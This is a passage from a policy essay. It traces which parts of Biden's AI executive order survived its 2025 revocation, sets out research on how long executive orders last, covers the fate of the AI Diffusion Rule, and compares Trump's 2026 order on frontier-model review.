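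The new administration also wanted screening. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that required officials to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days and to make funded researchers comply with the new version. The deadline passed that August without a revised text, leaving laboratories with a framework that was due to be revised or replaced. The change of administration still delayed screening by at least several months, because no statute kept the old requirement in force while officials wrote a new one.

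### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, days after Biden signed his order. The order does not mention the institute, and Congress had not created it. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. It survived the change of president, which suggests that a body like this can do so without a statute.

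The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept working under a new name. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complains of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", but the tasks it lists for CAISI include much of what a safety institute would do, such as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating whether their models pose risks to national security.

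The differences are in emphasis. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's order had also listed the danger that a model might evade human control through deception, which Lutnick neither named nor ruled out. He gave the centre new work on foreign AI systems, including the possibility of hidden backdoors, and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by other governments.

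The testing grew, and in May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. At that point, one could fairly have called CAISI the most successful survivor of the Biden policy.

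The US centre for AI safety has looked less secure since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that the government hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

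On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official attributed the move to problems of coordination with the Commerce Department.

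Critics cited by ABC News worry that the move could let officials alter or bury the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, and it is too early to tell. Without asking Congress, Trump's officials changed the centre's name, priorities, chain of command and practice of publishing results, and a later administration could change them all again. Bills to write the centre into law would limit some such changes.

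### What developers went on disclosing

Developers did not stop disclosing things when the reporting duty ended, but they now chose what to disclose.

The most substantial thing to survive was the access that CAISI's testers had to AI models, because testers learn more from trying an unreleased model directly than from reading a company's summary. According to NIST, developers frequently hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that officials can see what a model could do for someone who got past them. This access went beyond what Biden's order had required, since the order did not entitle officials to run tests themselves.

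NIST's announcement of the agreements covers testing before and after release, joint research and information sharing, but does not mention advance notice of planned training runs or reports of large computing clusters and of who holds a model's weights. Those were the parts of Biden's reporting duty that would have given the government warning before a model existed. The agreements also apply only to companies that sign them. NIST and MeriTalk name five, while BIS had expected its rule to cover up to 15.

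Developers also continued to publish safety reports, often called system cards, on many of their models, but they chose when to publish and which models to cover. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. That overstates the government's dependence on companies, given CAISI's 40 evaluations, but it is closer to the truth for everyone else, now that CAISI no longer publishes its reports. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has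 not said how it will monitor them.

It is hard to measure how much information the government lost, because the reports to BIS were confidential. The quarterly reporting had never started, so the government lost planned reports that it had barely begun to receive.

### Does a statute explain what survived?

Whether a measure had an underlying statute does not explain much about whether it survived. The reporting duty and the cloud rule each rested on an act of Congress, but neither became a working regulation. The AI Safety Institute continued without a statute of its own.

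A better explanation is that it matters whether a statute requires officials to act or only allows them to. The Defense Production Act and the emergency-powers law allow the government to demand reports and regulate cloud providers, so in 2025 it was free not to. The laws on federal AI use and on the NIST framework require officials to produce something, and in both cases something remains in place. This explanation fits all four parts that had a statute behind them.

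Two other explanations fit as well as the permissive statute behind the failed regulations. First, the duties that lapsed or stalled would have fallen on private companies, and the new administration openly opposed burdening AI companies. Most of what continued applied to the government itself or was voluntary. Second, the stalled regulations were unfinished, whereas the federal-use memos, the risk framework and the institute were already in place. Because all three explanations apply to the regulations that failed, six cases from a single order cannot show which mattered most.

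The administration's preferences probably explain most of what survived. It kept what it found useful, with or without a statute, and set aside what it disliked wherever the law allowed. None of the six parts shows what happens when a statute requires officials to do something the president opposes, which is the case that matters most for anyone hoping to protect AI safety rules from a hostile successor. The Corporate Transparency Act comes closer, and the Treasury's exemption of American companies from it is not encouraging.

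The case is also a poor guide to how long an AI order would last under different politics. Trump had signalled the revocation for months before he took office, and a successor from Biden's own party would probably have let BIS finish its rule. Even Trump did not revoke all of Biden's orders on AI at once. Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on building AI data centres was not on the list of 78. Trump revoked it on 23 July and replaced it with his own plan for data centres. In June he amended, but did not revoke, a Biden order on cybersecurity that included a section on AI.

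## How long do executive orders usually last?

Executive Order 14110 lasted just under 15 months, which is short for an executive order. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) covers the nearly 6,500 orders that presidents issued between 1937 and 18 January 2021. Presidents have never revoked 74% of these orders, excluding ceremonial ones such as those creating medals or closing offices for a holiday.

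The manuscript *Between Two Fires* tracks 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013, which allows a rough estimate of how long they last. Presidents revoked 972 of them (32.9%). Counting orders that a later one replaced entirely is part of why this share is high. The 2,951 orders spent a combined 62,820 years in the data, so presidents revoked between one and two a year for every hundred in force. If that rate were constant, an order would have a better than even chance of lasting 40 years. But the rate varies widely because some orders are much more likely to be revoked than others.

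### Disagreement between presidents

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017), which later research on revocation risk builds on, applied survival analysis to executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Medical researchers use this method to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here it measures the time from when a president signs an order to when a president revokes it. Many orders were still in force in 2013, so their full lifespans were unknown. Dropping them would make orders seem shorter-lived than they are, since only the revoked ones would remain. Survival analysis keeps them and uses what is known, for example that an order from 1990 still in force in 2013 had lasted at least 23 years. It then estimates the yearly risk that a president revokes a surviving order, and how much each circumstance raises or lowers that risk.

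Thrower's theory is that presidents revoke the orders they disagree with most. An order should therefore be more likely to be revoked under a president of the other party. It should be less likely to be revoked if it was signed while the other party controlled Congress, because the president who signed it probably moderated it to avoid a fight. Her results supported the theory.

Thrower's results turned out to be fragile when Lowande and Poznansky repeated the analysis in the supplement to their article. They first corrected errors in the data, including 65 orders whose revocation was credited to the wrong president. With Thrower's own control variables, the corrected data gave broadly similar results. But the estimated effect of divided government was positive, negative or negligible depending on which controls they included. The effect of disagreement between the issuing president and the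 sitting one held up best, whether measured by party or by ideological distance. One likely reason the estimates varied is that survival analysis treats each order's fate as independent, while a president can revoke dozens of orders with one signature.

*Between Two Fires* uses a different model, which estimates the yearly chances of revocation and of substantive amendment together. In the table below, a positive number means the circumstance makes the change more likely, and a negative number means it makes the change less likely.

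| Circumstance | Revocation | Amendment | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party controls Congress now | −1.03 | No clear effect | No, Republicans held both houses in January 2025 |
| Other party controlled Congress at signing | No clear effect | No clear effect | Partly, Republicans held the House |
| Order cites a statute less than a year old | −0.18 | +0.17 | The reporting duty relied on a 1950 statute |
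| Ideological distance from the current president | +0.33 | No clear effect | Large |
| Length (logarithm of word count) | +0.10 | +0.35 | Very long |
| Mention in the *New York Times* | +0.07 | No clear effect | Yes |

The current Congress has the largest effect on whether an order is revoked. Moving from unified to divided government cuts the odds of revocation by 86%, according to the manuscript, which suggests that presidents hold back when Congress could punish them with hearings or hostile laws. A Democratic House probably would not have saved the AI order, because Trump had been promising for months to revoke it.

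Ideological distance has a modest effect. It is the gap between the old order and the closest policy the current president could get without provoking Congress, and it ranges from zero to a little above 0.6. Moving from the lowest value to the highest would raise a yearly risk of 1.1% to about 1.8%.

Citing a statute would lower the same yearly risk by nearly 40%, but only if Congress passed the statute in the year before the order. Such an order often carries out something Congress has just asked for. The protection may therefore come from that request, and the Defense Production Act, which contains none, would offer much less. Orders that cite a recent statute are also more likely to be amended, so their content may change even if they stay in force.

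### Results that are hard to undo

Lowande and Poznansky argue that politics explains only part of the pattern. A president gains little from revoking an order whose results he can't reverse. He can cancel a predecessor's instruction to sell federal land, for example, but land already sold will still belong to the buyer.

To test this, they sorted orders into two groups. An order counts as hard to undo if it does at least one of the following:

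- releases assets or personnel that the government cannot easily recover, as when it sells land or declassifies documents
- physically moves or alters property
- assigns assets or personnel to a specific purpose, as when it deploys troops or reserves land for wildlife.

They judged each order by what it does and did not check what happened afterwards. One order from the period set aside land in Nevada for bombing practice, and it counts even though the government later found another use for the land. An order that only tells officials to write regulations or sit on a committee does not count, whatever the officials do next.

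About 41% of all orders counted as hard to undo. Presidents had revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the others. A computer sorted 63% of the orders by looking for set phrases in their titles. The researchers read the rest without seeing the date or the president's name, and they agreed 88.5% of the time on a trial sample of 200 orders.

The sorting is crude in places. The phrases that mark an order as hard to undo include "imposing sanctions", although a later president can lift sanctions with another order. Trump did so on his first day back in office, when he revoked Biden's 2024 sanctions over the West Bank. The finding is still plausible, and a case study of police equipment supports it. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets that the Pentagon had passed on to local police. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but by then the Pentagon had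 scrapped much of the equipment. The value of the controlled equipment held by police fell slightly, from $1.17 billion at the end of Obama's presidency to $1.13 billion at the end of 2018.

The AI reporting duty, by contrast, would have produced results only while officials kept asking for reports, so the results ended when Trump revoked the order. Only the information that companies had already given BIS in 2024 remained, and newer models soon replaced the ones it described.

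AI orders will usually be easy to undo. Fewer than 10% of technology orders and fewer than 8% of domestic commerce orders count as hard to undo, compared with 73% of transportation orders. A president can reserve public land or send troops, but the government owns very little of the AI industry. Hard-to-undo orders have also become rarer overall. They were the majority until the early 1950s but have been about one in five since Reagan, so averages that go back to 1937 overstate how durable modern orders are.

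### What the models would have predicted

Lowande and Poznansky estimate an average 11% chance that a president revokes an order during the next full presidential term. The chance rises by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president comes from the other party, and by about 3 points if the president who signed the order did so while his party controlled Congress.

The simplest version of their model can be applied to Executive Order 14110. It starts from a fixed value and adds a number for each circumstance that applies, and for each combination of them. The AI order was easy to undo, Biden signed it under a divided Congress, and the next president was an opponent whose party controlled both houses. The total is

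−2.395 + 0.518 + 1.455 − 0.979 = −1.401,

where −2.395 is the fixed value, 0.518 is for the divided Congress at signing, 1.455 is for the opposing successor, and −0.979 is for the combination of the two. The model then converts the total into a probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^1.401) ≈ 0.20.

Under the model, the order had a 20% chance of being revoked by the end of the next term. With a Democratic successor and a Democratic Congress, the chance would have been 13%. For an order with the same politics but results that were hard to undo, it would have been about 10%, though that estimate is very imprecise.

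The 20% depends on counting Congress as divided in October 2023, when Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate. If Congress is counted as unified, the chance rises to 28%, the highest this version of the model gives for any order.

One revocation cannot refute a forecast that gave it a 20% chance, since events with that probability happen often. Biden's orders as a group are a better test of the forecast.

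### The revocations of 2025 and earlier transitions

Trump revoked 78 actions on 20 January 2025, 67 of them executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda, according to the White House's published list. He revoked 18 more on 14 March in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Six of these were executive orders, and another six were Biden's uses of the Defense Production Act for products such as heat pumps, solar panels and infant formula.

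The two lists total 73 executive orders within 60 days. Among the 12 presidents from Truman to Obama, the most in the same number of days was Reagan's 22, according to a count by the public policy scholars James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017). By January 2026, 104 of Biden's 162 orders had been revoked, according to The Washington Times (2026). That is 64%, although the article, which its staff wrote with the help of AI, gives 62%.

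*Between Two Fires* gives figures for three earlier changes of party:

| New president | Predecessor's orders revoked in the first year | Amended |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 25 | 8 |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 9 | 4 |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 11 | 2 |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 104 | No comparable count |

Obama signed about 35 orders a year for eight years, and Trump revoked 11 of them, or about 4%, in 2017. Revocations may have started rising before 2025. By January 2025, 72 of Trump's 220 first-term orders (33%) were no longer in force, including many that Biden had revoked.

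The 2025 figure is about two to three times what the model would have predicted for Biden's orders, and Trump reached it in the first year of his term. Part of the excess is housekeeping. Six of the 67 orders on the January list only set out who would take charge of a department if its head were absent, and Biden had signed them 17 days earlier. Others had already served their purpose, such as the order creating a commission on the Supreme Court, which had reported in 2021. But housekeeping can't explain most of the gap. The models are based on presidents who mostly left their predecessors' orders in place, whereas Trump revoked many of Biden's in 2025.

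### How one order from 1986 distorts the averages

In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once with Executive Order 12553. These made up about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data for 1937 to 2013. The White House described the orders as obsolete or inactive, and most had long since served their purpose. The administration got favourable press for cutting red tape, but very little policy changed.

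Including the 1986 order adds hundreds of revocations that had nothing to do with disagreement between presidents. Thrower's main effects weaken when she leaves it out. The 1986 order also shows that an order can stop having any effect decades before anyone revokes it. This must be true of some of the 74% of orders that presidents have never revoked, so that figure overstates how many old orders are still in effect.

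Ordinary revocations are often not political reversals. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents of the signer's own party made most revocations, and that the signer himself made 29% of them, usually a sign that he was updating his own policy.

These corrections explain why published figures differ so much. Lowande and Poznansky's data contain about 1,600 revocations. Removing the 29% leaves about 1,140, and also removing the 1986 batch leaves about 780, or 12% of the 6,500 orders. Pfiffner and Lee, whose count seems to leave out the 1986 batch, found that later presidents had reversed 508 of the 4,244 orders since Truman, also 12%.

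Pfiffner and Lee found that a change of party had almost no effect on how many orders new presidents reversed. They reversed an average of 7.8 orders a year after a change of party and 7.1 when their own party kept the White House (the article prints these averages as percentages). The count covers orders of any age, including old ones that presidents reversed only to tidy up, which would hide a political effect on recent orders. Lowande and Poznansky looked only at the term after an order was signed, and found that a change of party did have an effect.

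### Do these averages apply to contested rules on industry?

The averages are a poor guide to how long a contested rule on industry will last, because most executive orders are very different. A Pew Research Center analysis found that Clinton, Bush and Obama used orders most often to change commissions, boards and committees, and next most often for agencies and their employees. Few later presidents have a reason to contest those. Pfiffner and Lee write that the rare orders that set policy are the ones that "keep changing". Rules on government secrecy changed direction under Carter, Reagan and Clinton in turn, much like the order on union notices.

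Some evidence counts against dismissing the averages entirely. Lowande and Poznansky compared their data with independent significance ratings for 3,512 orders from 1947 to 2002. The hard-to-undo orders, which last longer, tended to be more significant than the rest, so orders do not survive only because they are trivial. But this is much better evidence that an order moving government property will last than that an order making companies file reports will.

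A contested order can also last if it creates supporters who defend it. *Persistent unilateral action* uses a formal model to argue that a sympathetic president can strengthen a weak interest group with an order, and the group can then soften opposition to the policy. The AI reporting duty was poorly suited to creating such supporters. Its costs fell on a few large companies, while its benefits were spread across the public, and outside groups could not use the confidential reports. *Between Two Fires* found that presidents were more likely to revoke orders in areas with many interest groups.

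Thrower acknowledged on Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, that her study covers pressures from outside the executive branch and not how officials drafted an order. It is therefore unclear whether careful drafting would have helped the AI order last, though it is hard to see how wording could have deterred a successor who revoked it by number in a list.

For a contested order that puts a continuing duty on companies, it is better to forecast that the order will last until the other party wins the White House than to use any of these averages. By this forecast, the reporting duty was about as likely in October 2023 to end in January 2025 as the Democrats were to lose the 2024 presidential election. The forecast fails when both parties want the policy. For example, Biden kept Trump's order on foreign cloud customers, and Trump left it in force when he returned to office.

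## Would a finished regulation have lasted longer?

Officials who expect the next president to revoke an order can try to turn it into a regulation first. BIS came close to doing this with its reporting rule for AI developers. If it had published a final version, Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 would not have ended the rule, because the rule rested on the Defense Production Act. His officials would have had to remove it separately.

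### Reasons that a court can review

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected car makers' argument that courts should review the repeal of a regulation as leniently as a decision never to regulate. In 1977 the Transportation Department had required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration repealed the requirement in 1981, before it applied to any car. Car makers planned to put detachable automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and the department's safety agency doubted that these would save many lives. The Court found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. The department adopted a revised requirement in 1984.

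Later rulings made clear that an agency can still change its policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the Court held that an agency need not prove its new policy is better than the old one. The agency must acknowledge the change, stay within its statute and give good reasons. It owes a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

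In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to end a programme that shielded about 700,000 people who came to the country as children from deportation. It did so partly because the department had ignored how much those people relied on the programme. Officials had announced the programme's end in September 2017, but it was still running when Trump left office in January 2021, even though it rested on a 2012 memo rather than a regulation.

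Under these rulings, BIS would have had to explain why information it called vital in 2024 was no longer worth collecting. That looks manageable, since it could have pointed to the cost to companies or to the voluntary testing agreements, and nobody depended heavily on quarterly reports on training runs.

Someone would also have had to sue, and it is hard to think of anyone who could have brought the case. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury. State Farm was an insurer that would pay for crash injuries, and some of the plaintiffs in *Regents* faced deportation. The reports to BIS were confidential, so outside groups would have lost no information when the reporting stopped, and AI companies had no reason to challenge the removal of a duty they had to meet.

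### The risk of finishing a rule late

Congress has a faster way to remove a regulation than passing an ordinary law. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and they then have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to disapprove it by special procedures. A limit on debate prevents a filibuster, so the Senate needs only a simple majority, though the president can still veto the resolution. If an agency submits a rule near the end of a session, the period starts again in the next one. A new Congress and a new president can therefore remove rules that the previous administration finished in its last months. This happened in March 2001 to a rule on workplace injuries that Bill Clinton's officials had finished the previous November, and in early 2017 to 14 rules from the end of Barack Obama's term.

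The Congressional Review Act let the new Republican Congress overturn Biden's rules if they were finalized in or after August 2024. BIS didn't propose its reporting rule until September, so Congress could have overturned any final version.

When Congress disapproves a rule, the agency also cannot issue another in "substantially the same form" unless a new law allows it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress had struck down a finished BIS rule, a later president would have lost much of the ability to use section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which the unfinished proposal left available.

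Congress probably would not have disapproved the reporting rule, though. Each resolution takes up Senate time, and the rule affected 15 companies at most. Congress did not disapprove the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader and more unpopular regulation issued in the same period, when rules were open to disapproval. The administration dealt with that rule by other means.

### The statute decides how much procedure applies

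The requirements that agencies take public comments and face review in court come mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Congress has exempted some agency actions from parts of that act, including those BIS takes under the two statutes it has used most for AI.

Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations from the 1946 Act's rulemaking sections but imposes similar duties. The government must allow at least 30 days for comments and answer them in the final text, and it can skip this step only for temporary rules in urgent circumstances. BIS allowed 30 days for comments on its reporting proposal. The exemption does not cover the sections on court review, so a finished reporting rule would have had nearly the same formal protection as an ordinary regulation.

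The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 offers much less protection. It authorises the president to control exports of sensitive goods and technology, mainly through the Commerce Department, and exempts these controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and court review. The previous export statute had the same exemptions, but its U.S. Code section, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, declared Congress's intent that the public should comment on new controls before they took effect, where practicable. The 2018 Act requires the president to notify committees of Congress before changing the export regulations and to explain the changes, according to the U.S. Code. Companies can still argue in court that a control is unconstitutional or goes beyond the statute, but they cannot ask a judge to test the department's reasons as the Supreme Court did in *State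 Farm*.

| | Ordinary regulation | Defense Production Act | Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment before a change | Usually | At least 30 days, except for urgent temporary rules | Not required |
| Court review of the agency's reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Congress can disapprove a new rule by the fast procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

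BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. It was an interim final rule under the export statute, issued without taking comments first. The rule extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and caps on the computing power that most other countries could import. It also controlled the export of model weights for the first time, covering models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the general threshold in Biden's order, unless the developer had published the weights.

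The rule took legal effect at once, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. In practice, exporters never had to follow it, although it was binding law.

The press release did not repeal the rule. The webpage version said Commerce "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. In January 2026 the department explained that it had only begun the process, and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda had said BIS would rescind "portions" of the rule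 and write a more streamlined framework.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the decision not to enforce was such a rule. Commerce had argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement, an argument GAO accepts in some cases. For example, when the Education Department gave student borrowers a year without penalties for missed payments, GAO did not require it to notify Congress, because the payments were still due and interest still accrued. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside a whole regulation for everyone it covered. Commerce had also said that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace",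 which GAO treated as evidence that the department had changed companies' rights and duties.

The decision changed little. GAO cannot force an agency to enforce a rule, and Trump could have vetoed a resolution against the non-enforcement policy. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record. Less than three weeks later, BIS issued guidance that still treated the policy as in effect. The policy would also be hard to challenge in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review a decision not to enforce. The Court left open challenges to an agency that abandons its statutory responsibilities altogether.

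The unenforced text had some effect on companies. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might take a different view. Companies could argue that they had relied on the press release, but no court had tested that defence.

Stopping enforcement also put an older rule in doubt. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies based in China, even for use in a third country. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had merged this requirement into its own worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the older one still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that it did, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The law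 firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the guidance resolved an ambiguity that the rollback had created. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, argued that Commerce had partly suspended its controls on Chinese firms for a year. BIS may be right about the law, but exporters would hardly have needed to ask if it had been clear.

BIS has since formally repealed the rule through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and notes that the rule "has never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal covers most of the rule, including the control on model weights, but keeps a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of controls on some foreign-made chips. Repealing the control on weights also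 removed the 10^26 threshold. BIS deleted the definition of "model weights" as well, as Gayed (2026) points out in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter.

The rule's text had stayed in the regulations for 22 months, 18 of them after Commerce told its officials to ignore it. The export statute did not cause this, since it would have let BIS delete the rule in May 2025 without taking comments. More likely, the administration had already got what it wanted by ending enforcement and could not settle on a replacement.

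### How quickly the same statute lets BIS act

The document that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule also created a new control. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad, although they could not freely import them. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

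BIS set the line at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so the line falls at about

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,400 chips.

That many A100s would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. The cluster threshold in Biden's order was about 130 times higher than the control's.

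BIS (2026) released the text on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The new rule narrows that position considerably.

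The four days do not include the preparation, and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited". The export statute removed the stage between publication and legal force, which usually takes months for an ordinary regulation. Political pressure helped too. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The older proposal on cloud providers' foreign customers, which rests on the emergency-powers law, is still pending.

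BIS's press release also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. Under an ordinary statute, a challenger could have argued in court that BIS had not exercised its own judgement, but the export statute leaves little room for that claim.

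A later administration could loosen the control just as fast, and BIS had already used the same power to loosen chip export controls earlier in the year. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it appeared. The default had been to refuse licences to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Officials now consider applications case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains.

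Chip controls on China have nevertheless lasted. Morrison Foerster traces them to October 2022 and describes the long-term trend as expansion, with interruptions. They survived a change of party even though their statute offers almost no procedural protection, probably because both parties want them in some form. The AI Diffusion Rule had the same legal footing, but the new administration thought it "ill-conceived".

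### How long would the reporting rule have lasted?

If BIS had published the reporting rule in December 2024, the first notifications could have been due on 15 January or 15 April 2025. The Treasury stopped enforcing the company-ownership law about six weeks after the inauguration, and Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before its compliance date. BIS would probably have collected one round of notifications, or none. Companies that then stopped reporting would have taken a small legal risk, because section 705 allows a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful failure to comply.

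The regulation's text would have outlasted the reports it required. To repeal it lawfully, BIS would have had to take comments and write a defensible explanation, which might have taken a year or two at the pace it worked on the AI Diffusion Rule. Until then, a president who wanted the reports could have restarted them by instructing BIS. This is an advantage over an executive order, but it matters only if a sympathetic president takes office before the repeal is finished, and a four-year administration has ample time to finish one.

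A regulation adds the most durability when it is issued under an ordinary statute, the agency finishes it early in a president's term, and it benefits people who could sue to keep it. The car safety rule met the last condition because insurers had money at stake. A reporting rule might meet it if companies had to publish part of what they reported, since courts have sometimes let people sue over the loss of information that a law entitles them to. The Defense Production Act's limits on disclosing confidential information would have made publication difficult. Under the export statute, a regulation is not much harder to undo than an executive order.

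If BIS had finalized its proposed reporting rule in late 2024, the likely result would have been one round of notifications to the government and a year or two in which the requirement was law but unenforced.

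## What has the executive branch put in the order's place?

Trump did not replace the reporting duty when he revoked Executive Order 14110. For more than 16 months afterwards, longer than Biden's order had lasted, the main federal check on new AI models was CAISI's voluntary testing. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a separate legal power to take two models away from the public.

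### From a free hand to a review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. By early May the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). This was a sharp turn from December 2025, when Trump signed an order to discourage state regulation of AI, in line with what Morrison Foerster (2025) called a lighter-touch agenda.

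Trump called off a planned signing in May, on the 21st according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the version he signed 12 days later cut the review window from 90 days to 30. Tech Jack Solutions calls the 90-day review mandatory, but Semafor, the better source, calls it voluntary. If Semafor is right, the industry won a shorter review, but companies could already have refused the longer one.

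Trump followed the order with a national security memorandum on 6 June. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the two together as a shift to a more "custodial" stance.

### What the order asks of developers

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security took the lead. The Commerce Department, which had run Biden's reporting survey, had only a consulting role.

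The first task was to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

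The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. It can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days run before release to those partners, not before release to the public. For example, a developer that planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September and release the model to the public later still. This sequence makes sense for hacking in particular, because hospitals, banks and utilities that get early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair their systems before attackers use it. Other parts of the order have the same purpose, such as a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute the repairs.

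Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The order also contains the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if officials took longer than 30 days.

### How it differs from Biden's order

Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the new order an important step. Democratic Senator Mark Warner also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". "Redo" is only partly right, because the two orders have little in common beyond their subject.

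| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
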